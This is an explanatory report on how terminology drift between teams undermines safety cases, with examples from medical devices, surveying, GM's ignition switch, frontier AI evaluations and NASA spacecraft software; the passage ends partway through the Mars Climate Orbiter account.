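# Terminology drift between teams and how it undermines safety assessments

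## Safety cases and the ways a shared word can differ in meaning

Before a railway signalling system, a nuclear plant or a medical device goes into service, someone usually has to show that it is safe enough to use. In many industries the people responsible do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Designers, suppliers, testers and regulators all contribute to it, and they do not always mean the same thing by the same word. Terminology drift occurs when a word's meaning comes to differ between teams or changes over time. It can undermine a safety assessment because a reader who takes a word in the wrong sense may accept evidence about one thing as proof of another. The problem is old in engineering and now also arises in AI, where developers, outside testers and legislators use words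 such as "isolated", "catastrophic" and "misalignment" without one agreed meaning.

### What a safety case contains

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces safety cases to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes an older style of regulation, in which an operator claimed safety by meeting the regulator's detailed requirements. Under a safety case regime, the operator has to make the argument for safety. This makes wording more important, because the operator now has to define terms like "acceptably safe" and persuade other people to read them the same way.

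Hawkins works through a simple example, an infusion pump that gives patients controlled doses of insulin. The claim at the top is that the infusion pump is "adequately safe for routine use". Next to the claim stands its context, which pins down three phrases:

- "Infusion pump" means the device in the pump design document, as shipped to wholesalers.
- "Adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable, a standard that a named guidance document spells out.
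- "Routine use" means use as the user's guide directs, for the conditions in the treatment guidelines.

The developers then argue hazard by hazard. The hazard log, the project's running list of what could go wrong, initially contains low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Each hazard leads to a narrower claim, and the developers keep dividing claims until they can support each one directly with evidence such as test results, training records or audit reports.

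All three defined phrases are key terms, which means the conclusion depends on them. If "routine use" comes to include a patient at home adjusting doses from memory, the meaning of the top claim changes even though its wording stays the same. Kelly uses the example of a house brick to show that almost anything is unsafe in the wrong setting, so nobody can argue that something is safe without saying where and how it will be used.

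The phrase "safety case" has two senses. Some standards use it for the argument and others for the document that presents it, and Kelly warns that a company can have a document called a safety case that contains no compelling argument. In *Safety Case Development*, Wilson, Kelly and McDermid found no definitive statement of what a safety case is, although the variants share a common purpose. From here on, "safety case" means the argument with its evidence, and "safety case report" means the document.

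### Where meaning is at risk

*Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), written by a British network of safety engineers, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, lists designers, suppliers, integrators, operators, maintainers, auditors, regulators and insurers among the interested parties. In a typical project, a supplier tests a component and hands over the results, which the developer's safety engineers fit into the safety argument. People who did not help write the argument then review it, and a customer or regulator decides whether to accept it. Operators must then keep to the argument's assumptions about use.

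At each of these handovers, people can easily pass on a word without its definition. Kelly notes that a safety case report normally summarises the evidence and refers readers to separate documents for the rest. A reviewer may therefore read "routine use" in the summary and never open the test plan that defined it. Wilson and colleagues, drawing on experience in the aerospace, automotive, nuclear and rail industries, found the links between such documents hard to keep consistent, and reported "surprising inconsistencies" between the analyses in practical safety cases. They also observed that a safety case often depends on knowledge that a few key people have not written down. That knowledge may not be passed on when another company takes over the work. In their experience, however, skilled engineers usually reached a sound result, and flaws were more likely to be introduced later, during maintenance.

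Independent review helps, though perhaps less with differences in word meaning than with other problems. Hawkins values outside reviewers because they can spot unstated assumptions, but a reviewer who already understands a familiar word in one way has little reason to question it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group rightly asks authors to justify any difference between the basis of their evidence and the context of their claim, but authors can only justify differences they have noticed. When the group published its guidance, its paper on assurance cases across the supply chain was still in preparation.

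The glossary in the same guidance notes that many risk terms have other definitions in other sectors and standards, but the group judged that the differences have little effect on the issues the guidance discusses. That is plausible for general advice, but the differences are more likely to matter in a claim about one pump in one hospital.

### Four relations between two vocabularies

A useful way to sort these differences comes from research on expert systems, programs that gave advice based on knowledge collected from specialists. In *Comparing Conceptual Structures* (1989), Shaw and Gaines wanted to combine several specialists' knowledge without forcing a false agreement on them, so they asked whether any two people shared the word and whether they shared the concept.

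| | Same word | Different words |
|---|---|---|
| **Same concept** | Consensus | Correspondence |
| **Different concepts** | Conflict | Contrast |

Consensus needs little comment. Two electricians who read "10 amperes" on a drawing expect the same current, because an international standard fixes the unit.

Correspondence wastes time but is seldom dangerous once somebody notices it. In Hawkins's paper, the device starts out as an "infusion pump", but the top claim in a later version of the diagram is about an "insulin pump". Both names refer to the same design document, so no harm follows.

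The standard engineering joke about conflict concerns the word "closed". A closed electrical switch lets current through, but a closed hydraulic valve stops the flow. According to Hydraulics & Pneumatics' *Hydraulic-Electric Analogies, Part 3*, "closed" first described the complete loop that current needs, and people then applied the word to the switch. Each usage makes sense within its own trade, but a hydraulics technician may misread an electrician's instruction.

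An example of contrast is cavitation, the formation of vapour bubbles when the pressure in a liquid falls too low. Hydraulic engineers worry about it, but electrical circuits have no equivalent, so electricians have neither the word nor the idea. Shaw and Gaines thought contrast made communication very difficult but should not cause confusion, presumably because people ask about an unknown word but not about a familiar one.

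Their label "conflict" is a little unfortunate, since two people in conflict in this sense may not disagree about anything, and may even believe they agree. Drift between teams belongs in this cell of the grid.

Shaw and Gaines tried their method on geographers who specialised in mapping techniques. One expert rated a set of techniques on scales of his own, such as "requires no model" to "requires model". A colleague then rated the same techniques on the same scales without seeing the first set of scores. Their ratings clearly matched on four of the 12 scales and clearly differed on five. For example, they disagreed about whether probability mapping requires a model. When the researchers asked why, they found that the two experts meant different things by "model".

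Working very closely together had not protected these two experts from this problem. However, the numbers come from a single pair, in a demonstration of a method. A mismatch in scores may also reflect a real difference of opinion about the techniques, and the paper reports asking the experts about only one example, "model". One of the five mismatched scales, on whether a technique honours the data points, matched well in another comparison, probably because of the order in which the researchers collected and discussed the ratings. The study is therefore good evidence that close colleagues can use a technical word differently without knowing it, but not of how often this happens.

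### Two cases the grid leaves out

The grid compares two people at one moment, so it doesn't cover a word whose meaning changes over the years, or a name that stays the same while someone changes the thing it names.

The word "foot" came to have two meanings in the United States in 1959, when the country redefined the unit but temporarily let surveyors keep the old one. The old foot is longer by two parts in a million, according to *U.S. Survey Foot*, a set of answers from NIST, the US measurement standards agency. Over a mile that comes to about a hundredth of a foot, but a map coordinate of 1,000,000 feet shifts by two feet. NIST recounts that the exception should have ended when the government readjusted the national survey network in 1986, but people kept using the old foot. Most people outside surveying did not know there were two versions, and users sometimes assumed one while their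 software used the other. NIST lists misreported positions, boundary disputes and project delays among the consequences. It declared the old foot obsolete at the end of 2022.

A name can also stay the same when the part it refers to changes, as happened at General Motors. Some of its cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, had an ignition switch that turned too easily out of the "run" position. Valukas (2014), the lawyer GM hired to investigate, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* that an engineer approved a stiffer switch in 2006 without changing the part number. For years, investigators could not understand why accident data differed so markedly before and after the 2008 model year when, as far as they knew, the switch was the same. In 2013 an outside expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took the switches apart and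 compared them. Hawkins lists a milder version of this problem among the challenges to his pump argument, which is that the design document may not match the pump as manufactured. If it doesn't, even a perfectly clear definition of "infusion pump" would describe the wrong pump.

### What terminology drift is not

The GM case is on the border between terminology drift and concealment. The engineer who approved the change later told GM's safety engineers that he had never changed the switch. Valukas's report, in a passage quoted by Fortune (2014), calls the decision to keep the part number deliberate, but the engineer said under oath that he did not remember making it. Whatever his state of mind, the investigators lacked a fact that someone at the company had once known. A glossary would not have supplied it, because everyone already agreed on what a part number was for. If someone knowingly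 withholds such a fact, the failure is concealment, and the unchanged name only makes the false answer easier to believe.

A plain mistake can also look like terminology drift. GM engineers knew from the start of production that the ignition switch could stall a moving car, but they did not consider this a safety issue. Valukas attributes this mainly to ignorance of the design, since the engineers who investigated in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the airbags would fail to deploy once the key had turned. Their reading of "safety issue" may still have played some part. The stall also disabled power steering and power brakes, and losing them would have counted as a safety issue under a stricter reading, even to engineers who knew nothing about the airbags.

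People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Kelly observes that absolute safety is unobtainable, so "acceptably safe" always depends on a notion of tolerable risk, which differs from person to person. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a customer who weighs safety against cost and function, and a regulator who cares mainly about safety. Two reviewers can accept the same definition, "as low as reasonably practicable", and still disagree about whether an extra alarm on the pump is worth its price.

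To check whether a dispute is only about a word, both sides can restate their positions without it. If they still disagree, for example about whether a certain rate of overdoses is too high, the dispute is about risk. If no disagreement remains, it was about the word. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers treats disputes about words mostly as obstacles to get past, but he allows that what some terms ought to cover is a serious practical question. This is true of many safety terms. If a rule requires extra protection against "catastrophic" failures, deciding what counts as catastrophic also determines who gets that protection.

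### The substitution test

The test for drift used throughout this report is to replace the key term with each team's own definition and see whether the conclusion still follows.

Suppose a laboratory reports that a pump is safe in "routine use", and a hospital relies on the report to send pumps home with patients. The laboratory meant use by trained staff who follow the user's guide, but the hospital takes the phrase to mean whatever patients do with the pump from day to day. The hospital is therefore inferring that the pump is safe when patients use it at home because it is safe when trained staff follow the guide. This inference seems valid only because of equivocation, the use of one term in two senses. It needs a bridging premise, which nobody has stated, that a pump that is safe when trained staff use it is also safe when patients do.

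Definitions can differ without invalidating a safety conclusion. If the laboratory had tested the pump both with trained staff and with patients at home, and the hospital took "routine use" to mean only use on its wards, their definitions would still differ. The conclusion would stand, though, because the evidence would cover more than the claim needs. When the term is a fixed name, the test replaces it with a description of the actual object. Writing down the torque of each switch would show that "The switch is the same in all model years" is false. But someone has to measure the torque first, and in general the test can only compare definitions that people have recorded or can be made to state.

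A failed substitution shows a gap in an argument, but the gap may not have affected what anyone did. The next step is to ask whether an agreed definition would have changed the decision. It would have for the electrician's instruction to "close" a valve, since the technician would have turned the handle the other way. It seems it would have for Mars Climate Orbiter too, which NASA lost in 1999 after two teams used different units for the same figures. For the two definitions of the foot, the answer depends on the job. NIST notes that the difference between them is smaller than the measurement error in many applications, but that it can put a point in the wrong place in a statewide coordinate. In the case of the GM part number, an agreed definition would not have changed the decision.

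It is harder to tell whether a difference in terminology led to a decision when the decision also had other causes. This requires evidence of what each team understood the word to mean at the time, and of what the people in charge would have done if everyone had understood it the same way. Managers under pressure to meet a deadline might have gone ahead under any definition, in which case a better glossary would have made the account of their decision clearer without changing the decision.

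## How a change of meaning breaks a safety argument

Suppose an outside evaluator tests an AI model and reports that it is "low risk". The developer's safety case has to show that the model is low risk, so it cites the report, which uses the same words as the claim.

By "low risk", though, the evaluator meant that its testers spent two weeks trying to get seriously harmful help out of the model and failed. Call this sense E. The developer means that releasing the model will not noticeably add to the harm people can already do, which is sense D. With the senses marked, the argument has three steps:

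1. The tests show that the model is low risk in sense E.
2. Any model that is low risk in sense E is also low risk in sense D.
3. Therefore the model is low risk in sense D.

Only steps 1 and 3 appear in the safety case. Step 2, the bridging premise, is missing because without the labels it reads "any low-risk model is low risk", which seems too obvious to write down.

### When the bridging premise holds

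A developer that relies on an evaluator's "low risk" finding assumes that any model meeting the evaluator's definition also meets its own. This is true if the evaluator's definition is at least as strict. For example, if the evaluator calls a model low risk only when fewer than one harmful request in 1,000 succeeds, and the developer would accept one in 100, the developer can rely on the report even though the two definitions differ. If the limits are swapped, the assumption is false, because a model that gives harmful help once in 200 requests meets the evaluator's limit but fails the developer's. The model may still be low risk by the developer's definition, since a model that gives such help once in 5,000 requests meets both limits, but the report doesn't establish that.

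Often neither of two definitions is stricter in every respect. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives three examples of catastrophic harm: tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and significant disruption of the social and political order. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes an earlier definition by Clymer and colleagues that starts at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars. A developer who had ruled out catastrophe under Clymer's lower thresholds would also have ruled out the deaths and financial losses in the first paper's examples. The developer would still have to rule out social and political disruption, which the quoted definition doesn't mention.

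Several AI developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. The argument that a model is safe because the developer followed its framework relies on an important premise, that following the framework avoids unacceptable risk. Buhl and colleagues say a safety case must also explain why that premise holds.

Turning a claim about one object into a claim about a similar object is a normal step in a safety case. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) calls it "substitution" (unrelated to the substitution test in the previous section). An author who takes this step openly has to defend the similarity, but in an equivocation the author takes it by accident, so nobody defends it. A reviewer who objects to the step has found what *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls an "undercutting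 defeater", a doubt about the inference from the evidence to the claim, which can apply even when the evidence itself is good.

Philosophers describe the mistake in slightly different ways. Palomar College's *Fallacies of Ambiguity* attributes it to an unstated premise that is false, such as "All slugs (taken as a group) are slugs (taken individually)". Stoneham (2003), in *On Equivocation*, argues that an equivocal argument is valid but the speaker lacks reasons for one of its premises. In "bats are mammals; bats have handles; so some mammals have handles", nobody has grounds for the second premise if "bat" means the animal throughout, or for the first if it means the sporting equipment throughout.

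The "low risk" argument fails in the same way. If the phrase has sense E throughout, the tests support the first step, but the developer has no reason to think that a model that is low risk in that sense is fit for release. If it has sense D throughout, the tests no longer support the first step. Stoneham's remedy is to keep to one reading and ask for reasons for every premise. Stoneham has one confused speaker in mind, but in a safety case the reasons are spread over several teams. The evaluator may have good grounds for its finding, and the developer for its release rule, even though the argument they have jointly produced has a gap.

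### A failure rate with three meanings

Suppose a subcontractor supplies a safeguard that should block dangerous requests to an AI model, and reports that it "fails 1% of the time". The subcontractor means that one dangerous request in 100 gets through. The developer reads the figure as one conversation in 100. The evaluator needs to know how likely a user who keeps asking is to get through at least once, and takes 1% as the answer.

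Suppose first that failures are independent, so the outcome of one request doesn't affect the odds for the next. The safeguard blocks each request with probability 0.99 and n in a row with probability 0.99^n, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^n. This is 18% for a conversation with 20 dangerous requests and 63% for a user who makes 100. To reduce that user's chance to 1%, the safeguard could let through only about one request in 10,000, a hundredth of the failure rate of the one the subcontractor tested.

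Real failures are probably not independent. A wording that gets past the safeguard once may work again, and some users know more ways around it than others. The table compares three safeguards that each let through 1% of all dangerous requests, and gives the share of users who get through at least once.

| Dangerous requests per user | Failures are independent | A tenth of users succeed 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% of users always succeed, the rest never |
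|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 20 | 18% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |

Clustering sharply reduces the number of users who ever get a harmful answer. But the total number of failures is the same in every column, so the few users who succeed in the last column do so on all 100 requests. Whether that is an improvement depends on the harm. If one answer is enough to do damage, the evaluator should count the users who get at least one. If the damage grows with each answer, a few people with unlimited access may be as dangerous as many people with one answer each.

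A persistent user may also learn from refusals, which would make later attempts more likely to succeed than the requests in the subcontractor's test. The 1% figure would not apply to those attempts, and even 63% could be too low.

The misreading is dangerous only when a rate per request is taken for a rate per user. If the subcontractor had found that 1% of persistent users get through in 100 attempts, the developer could safely have taken 1% as an upper limit on the rate per request, because every request that gets through comes from a user who is counted as getting through. This is true whether or not the failures are correlated.

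Buhl and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in their sample safety case by treating a risk as unacceptable if its chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million per year or higher. Anyone using a failure rate per request to show that a risk is below this threshold would have to estimate how many dangerous requests arrive in a year and how often a successful one leads to deaths. Those estimates are a bridging premise too, but the difference in units makes the premise hard to overlook.

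### What two reviewers found in real safety cases

Published safety cases can show whether such mistakes get into finished documents. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for faulty reasoning in three of them. One supported a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. Another, a preliminary study, considered how to argue that the whole European airspace is safe under a single air traffic organisation. The third concerned a Swiss radioactive waste store that has to stay safe for at least ten million years in a rock formation called Opalinus Clay.

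Two of the researchers read each argument separately, marked the reasoning they thought faulty, and then agreed on which of their comments pointed to real fallacies.

| Safety case | Pages reviewed | Fallacies | Of these, misleading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical separation | 9 | 29 | 4 |
| Whole European airspace | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| Opalinus Clay | 22 | 2 | 0 |

Ten of the 45 fallacies were fallacies of language, and Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* identifies all ten as ambiguity. The largest group was "using the wrong reasons", with 16 fallacies, 15 of which came from a single inference repeated in the vertical-separation argument. The conclusion of one passage was that the design of flight crew training was valid, but three of the four premises were only that someone had specified parts of the training. A careful reader can see that gap because "specified" and "valid"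 are different words. If both the premises and the conclusion had used "adequate", the gap would have been much harder to spot.

Greenwell and colleagues used these findings and five existing lists to compile 33 fallacies in eight categories. Equivocation is one of the linguistic fallacies, along with ambiguity, vagueness, suppressed quantification and vacuous explanation. The researchers sorted the list by type of argument so that reviewers could skip fallacies that didn't apply. A reviewer can skip the mathematical fallacies when an argument uses no statistics, for instance, but has to check for the linguistic ones because they may appear in any informal argument.

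The study shows that ambiguous wording gets into serious safety cases, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens. The researchers chose these three cases partly because people outside the field could follow them, and both aviation documents were preliminary. They also judged only the form of the arguments, so the study doesn't link any ambiguous phrase to an unsafe system.

### Can experts tell from context?

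Specialists can often cope with ambiguous words. When two meanings are far apart, the wrong one usually produces nonsense, and the reader tries the other. Stoneham's biology teacher, for example, can say "bats fly" without anyone thinking of cricket.

Equivocation is harder to notice when the two meanings are close. Stoneham discusses the argument that socialism is mistaken because it presupposes equality, which unavoidable differences between people make impossible. "Equality" could mean equal treatment or equal outcomes, and both premises sound reasonable at first. The only way to find out whether the speaker is equivocating is to ask for the reasons behind each premise. "1% of the time" is similarly ambiguous, because it could mean 1% of requests or 1% of conversations, and both are sensible to measure.

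Greenwell's two reviewers provide a little evidence on how well readers detect ambiguity. In the vertical-separation case, each marked two passages as ambiguous or misleading, and no passage was on both lists. They agreed more on the whole-airspace study, where one marked two passages and the other marked the same two plus four more. Neither was reading as an air traffic specialist, so a specialist might have found some of the passages clear.

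But specialists can all find a phrase clear and still understand it differently. The subcontractor's engineers work with logs that have one line per request, and the developer's staff may look at conversations all day. From context, the engineers can quickly and confidently take "1% of the time" to mean 1% of requests, while the staff take it to mean 1% of conversations. Shaw and Gaines's two geographers had worked together very closely and still meant different things by "model".

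Expertise probably helps most when the expert looks at how a team produced its evidence. Anyone who opened the subcontractor's test results would see that each row was a request. The objection is therefore reasonable for reviewers who trace a figure back to its source, but much weaker for those who work from a summary. Two reviewers and three documents are too few to show how much difference this makes in practice.

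### Why logic checkers miss it

If human readers disagree, it is tempting to hand the argument to a machine. Some researchers have proposed translating safety arguments into symbolic logic, so that a program can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Graydon illustrates the limits of this with a fictional Desert Bank, in a few lines of the logic programming language Prolog. The premises are, roughly:

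- Desert Bank is a bank.
- A bank is adjacent to a river.
- If something is a bank, it is adjacent to whatever banks are adjacent to.

Prolog derives the conclusion that Desert Bank is next to a river. A person can see that "bank" means a financial institution in one line and a riverside in another, but the program only compares symbols, and the symbol is the same in each line.

The program would reject the proof if the premises used two symbols, such as "bank_money" and "bank_river". Traditional logic calls the error of using one term in two senses the four-term fallacy, because a proper syllogism has only three terms. Greenwell and colleagues left it and other formal fallacies out of their list, on the grounds that a machine can check purely deductive arguments. But a machine can catch this fallacy only after somebody has done the hard part, which is to notice the two meanings and give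 them different symbols. A rule that every symbol has exactly one meaning doesn't help either. Stoneham gives the example of two people who know a "John Doe", one socially and one from his books. They can't decree that the name refers to one man, because they first have to find out whether it does.

Graydon surveyed 20 papers that proposed making safety arguments more formal. None offered substantial evidence that doing so improved the arguments, and none of the kinds of fallacy in Greenwell's three safety cases was strictly a matter of logical form. Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams, has a "context" element that links a short phrase to a fuller explanation elsewhere, which could be the definition of a key term. According to Graydon's *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, the definitions of the context element allow several interpretations,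 so readers may disagree about how it affects the main safety claim.

More recent tools try to check some of the meaning as well. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which the writer of an assurance case breaks each claim down into an object, a property and an environment. For a drone's software, these might be "ArduCopter software", "fit for purpose" and "intended environment". The writer also adds rules about which properties conflict, for example that a system cannot have both "no vulnerabilities" and "residual security risks". The program then searches the whole argument for violations.

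But if two teams both enter "low risk", the program records one property and finds no conflict. The program becomes useful once they enter "low risk per request" and "low risk per user", because a rule can then require the second and flag that it is missing. The tool also has "side-claims", which hold the justification for each step and would be a suitable place for a bridging premise. Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who tried the method on avionics and nuclear cases. Filling in the form may help even before any program runs, since an engineer who has to fill in "environment" may stop to ask what the other team meant.

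Language models can read ordinary prose, so they could in principle notice that two documents define a word differently, though even a very good model can only guess at a definition that neither team wrote down. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) found 14 works on using language models for safety arguments. Eight of these reported a study of how well the models did, and Graydon and Lehman judged that none had demonstrated efficacy. Models have improved a great deal since that survey, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

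### Borrowing the term "safety case"

An argument for using safety cases at all can have the same kind of gap. Researchers and companies have recently begun to write safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, reconstruct the reasoning behind this roughly as follows. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases. Those industries offer techniques that carry over to frontier AI. Therefore developers should use safety cases for frontier AI.

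Feakins and colleagues object that the safety case changed when it moved from safety engineering to AI. In safety engineering, a safety case begins with development and continues until the system goes out of service. In most of the AI work they discuss, it is mainly a justification for releasing a model that already exists. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not merely because the engines passed their tests. If none of the relevant techniques carry over, they argue, the record of safety cases in other industries no longer supports the conclusion that safety cases will work for AI.

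Feakins and colleagues' criticism fits the pattern of equivocation, though they don't use that term. The missing premise is that an argument written for release gives much the same assurance as one developed alongside the system. They also suspect that the newer usage has misled other researchers. A 2025 paper by Bowen and colleagues described British military standards as requiring evaluations only to confirm "a single compelling safety case", after which testing could stop. Feakins and colleagues call this reading questionable, but admit they can't tell whether it came from the AI literature or from a misunderstanding of the original idea.

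Some of their other criticisms are less convincing. They object that *Safety case template for frontier AI* attaches evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument in between. But engineers also attach evidence directly to claims at the bottom of a safety case, as Hawkins did with the infusion pump. The better objection is that "no risk" is far too broad a claim to put at the bottom.

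In the AI researchers' defence, Buhl and colleagues say openly that deployment is their main example, and mention that in some settings developers start a safety case before building the system and keep updating it. A careful reader can see the difference. An argument written only for release may also be worth having, even if the older method's track record doesn't support it. That record is weaker than the word "used" suggests, since Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective.

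Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to adopt more of the older method, including a systematic search for hazards and a record of the decisions made during training. Otherwise, they think the practice of presenting safety evidence at release should have a different name.

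## Misread interfaces in spacecraft software and requirements documents

Greenwell and colleagues showed that ambiguous wording gets into safety cases, but they did not show that it makes systems unsafe. Software errors let researchers study the problem more directly, because engineers log the errors they find in testing and researchers can trace each one to the misunderstanding behind it. The documents that matter most here are requirements, which state what the software must do, and interface specifications, which define what one team's product passes to another's, including formats and units.

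### Safety-related errors on Voyager and Galileo

In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) studied software errors that engineers found late in the development of NASA's Voyager and Galileo spacecraft, during integration and system testing. Lutz focused on the 87 Voyager errors and 122 Galileo errors with "potentially significant or catastrophic effects".

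Lutz traced each program fault to the human mistake behind it, such as misunderstanding an interface specification, and then to what had made that mistake likely in the running of the project. One such cause was too little contact between the programmers and the systems engineers, who are responsible for making the parts of a spacecraft work together.

| Class of fault | What was wrong in the program | What Lutz found |
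|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | A function was present but did not do what the requirements asked | 52% of the safety-related errors on Voyager, 47% on Galileo |
| Operating | A necessary operation was missing | Often a missing check that incoming data were reasonable |
| Conditional | A condition or limit had the wrong value | 73% of these faults were safety-related |
| Interface | The software interacted wrongly with another component | Overwhelmingly due to miscommunication between teams |

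The main human cause of the behavioural, operating and conditional faults was a failure to recognise or understand a requirement. Interface faults came mainly from miscommunication between a development team and other teams, often between programmers and systems engineers, and much less from miscommunication within a team. Behavioural faults made up about half of the errors and the other two classes accounted for some of the rest, so interface faults made up less than 48% of the errors on Voyager and less than 53% on Galileo.

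Many of these errors came from missing information rather than terminology drift. Unwritten requirements contributed to nearly half of the safety-related errors that involved recognising requirements. Lutz found that the causes of interface faults included undocumented hardware behaviour and interface specifications that had never reached the programmers. The finding closest to drift is that imprecise or unsystematic specifications were more than twice as likely to lie behind safety-related functional faults as behind other functional faults, although "imprecise" covers more than words with two meanings.

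Similar misunderstandings occur outside spaceflight. *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (1991) covered about 700 errors in four commercial measurement and control products. Two of the four main ways errors arose involved misunderstood hardware or software interface specifications, and the other two involved misunderstandings of what the system or one of its modules was supposed to do.

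More recent figures also suggest that omissions are a large part of the problem. NASA's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023) attributes 40% of the errors in significant spaceflight software incidents to absent code, including code for missing requirements. Only 18% fell within the software discipline. These percentages are not directly comparable with Lutz's, because testing caught the errors Lutz studied, whereas these errors caused trouble in service.

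### What specialists leave out

*A Linguistic Analysis of Requirements Errors and Its Application* (Hanks, Knight and Strunk, 2001) draws on cognitive linguistics, the study of how language relates to thought, to explain why a competent specialist would leave out something that a programmer needs to know. A familiar word calls up a set of typical features, so speakers save effort by leaving out whatever they expect the listener to supply. For example, someone who hears "Look at that bird's nest!" looks up into a tree and expects to see twigs and perhaps some eggs, although the speaker mentioned none of these.

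This works well as long as both people supply the same features. It can fail because one word means different things to them, as "closed" does to an electrician and a hydraulics technician. Hanks and colleagues consider it "far more insidious" when both people have roughly the same thing in mind but the specialist's idea is more detailed. For example, "energy" has a precise set of properties in physics and a much looser meaning in everyday speech. A programmer who reads the word immediately finds a meaning for it and has no reason to think anything is missing.

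Specialists also choose narrower words than other people. Most of us call an animal a dog, not a mammal or a retriever, because that level of detail feels most natural. Within their own field, experts tend to find a more specific level natural. So they use the words that carry the most unstated knowledge, probably without feeling that they are using jargon.

The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 may have involved an omission of this kind. Leveson describes the most likely sequence in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*. Each landing leg had a sensor to detect touchdown, which tended to give a brief false signal when the leg unfolded. Engineers understood this behaviour. The requirements called for protection against premature touchdown signals but did not describe this one, and the programmers did not allow for it. The software probably treated the false signals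 as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, so the lander hit the ground at 22 metres per second.

Someone who knew the sensors may have understood "touchdown signal" to include the exception, while to a programmer it meant that the lander had touched down. Hanks's account fits this explanation, but it also fits a more ordinary one, that people under pressure forgot to write something down. The official inquiry into the lander's loss found that cost and schedule pressure had led the project to cut too many corners.

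Hanks and colleagues also report that Daniel Berry, a requirements researcher, found he described a system better when he knew nothing about its field than when he knew a little. With some knowledge, he overestimated his understanding and asked fewer questions. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests that partial familiarity with another team's work may be riskier than none.

### Words that readers only think they understand

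Hanks and colleagues tested their ideas on a 1,600-word extract from an international standard for systems that steer large ships along a planned route. The researchers acted as software developers and marked the terms that seemed to have a specialised meaning. A marine specialist found six they had missed. The researchers then drafted definitions for 102 terms, and the specialist checked them.

The specialist revised 55 of the 102 definitions (54%). Many of the changes were minor, but some altered the meaning considerably, and the definition of "bearing" was completely wrong. The term appeared five times in the extract, and the definitions of 38 other terms depended on it, directly or indirectly. Most of the indirectly dependent terms were unaffected by the error only because the researchers had misused "bearing" in their definition of "heading".

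The standard's glossary was not much help to outsiders. It defined "sway" as the "athwartships component of ship motion", which is clear only to someone who knows what "athwartships" means. Readers had to go through an average of five layers of definitions, and up to 12, to get from a term to everyday words. The specialist was unsure what some of the terms meant.

This was a small trial with one document and one specialist, and the researchers were testing their own method for recording definitions. The 54% includes both small corrections and serious mistakes, so it does not measure how often developers misread requirements in a way that matters. The mistake about "bearing" is still instructive, because intelligent readers who were deliberately looking for specialised words wrote down the wrong definition of a common navigational term.

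Berry (2007), in *Requirements Engineering*, separates the ambiguities that linguists usually study from those that come from the field in which people will use the software. The first kind can occur in any subject, as when a word has several dictionary meanings or a sentence has several grammatical structures. To resolve the second kind, a reader needs to know the field. Berry adds that legal contracts and laws have the same problems as software requirements, because all three use ordinary language and have to anticipate every contingency.

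Researchers call an ambiguity innocuous if all readers interpret it the same way, and nocuous if they interpret it differently, usually without noticing. For example, the requirement "The system shall record failed commands and sensor readings" could mean all sensor readings or only the failed ones. If everyone on the project takes it to mean all of them, the sentence needs no correction. If the programmer records only the failed readings and the tester expects all of them, the test will reveal the difference. The worst case is when the programmer and the tester share one interpretation and the customer has the other, because the software then passes its tests and the missing readings may go unnoticed until somebody needs them.

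An ambiguity is nocuous when people interpret the same sentence differently, so one careful reader cannot identify it alone. Several readers have to state separately what they think the sentence requires, so that someone can compare their answers. Asking them only whether the sentence is clear is not enough, because each may sincerely say yes while understanding it differently.

Software can do some of the checking. Hanks and colleagues built a tool that flagged missing definitions, duplicates and circular definitions, and it found two circles in the shipping extract. None of these checks compares a definition with what sailors mean by the term, so the marine specialist had to correct the definition of "bearing". A current language model, which has broad knowledge of seafaring, might well have questioned that definition.

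### One file and two units

The best-known interface error led to the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA launched in December 1998 to study Martian weather and relay signals from the Polar Lander. Lockheed Martin Astronautics in Denver built and operated the spacecraft, while the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California managed the mission and handled navigation.

The orbiter controlled its orientation with spinning flywheels. Sunlight pressing on its single solar panel gradually added momentum to the wheels, so small thrusters had to fire periodically to let them slow down. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path. Ground software calculated the size of the push and wrote it to a file, which JPL's navigators used to work out where the orbiter was going.

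NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) found that the ground software wrote impulse, which is force multiplied by time, to a file in pound-force seconds. The interface specification required newton-seconds, and the navigators' software read the numbers as newton-seconds.

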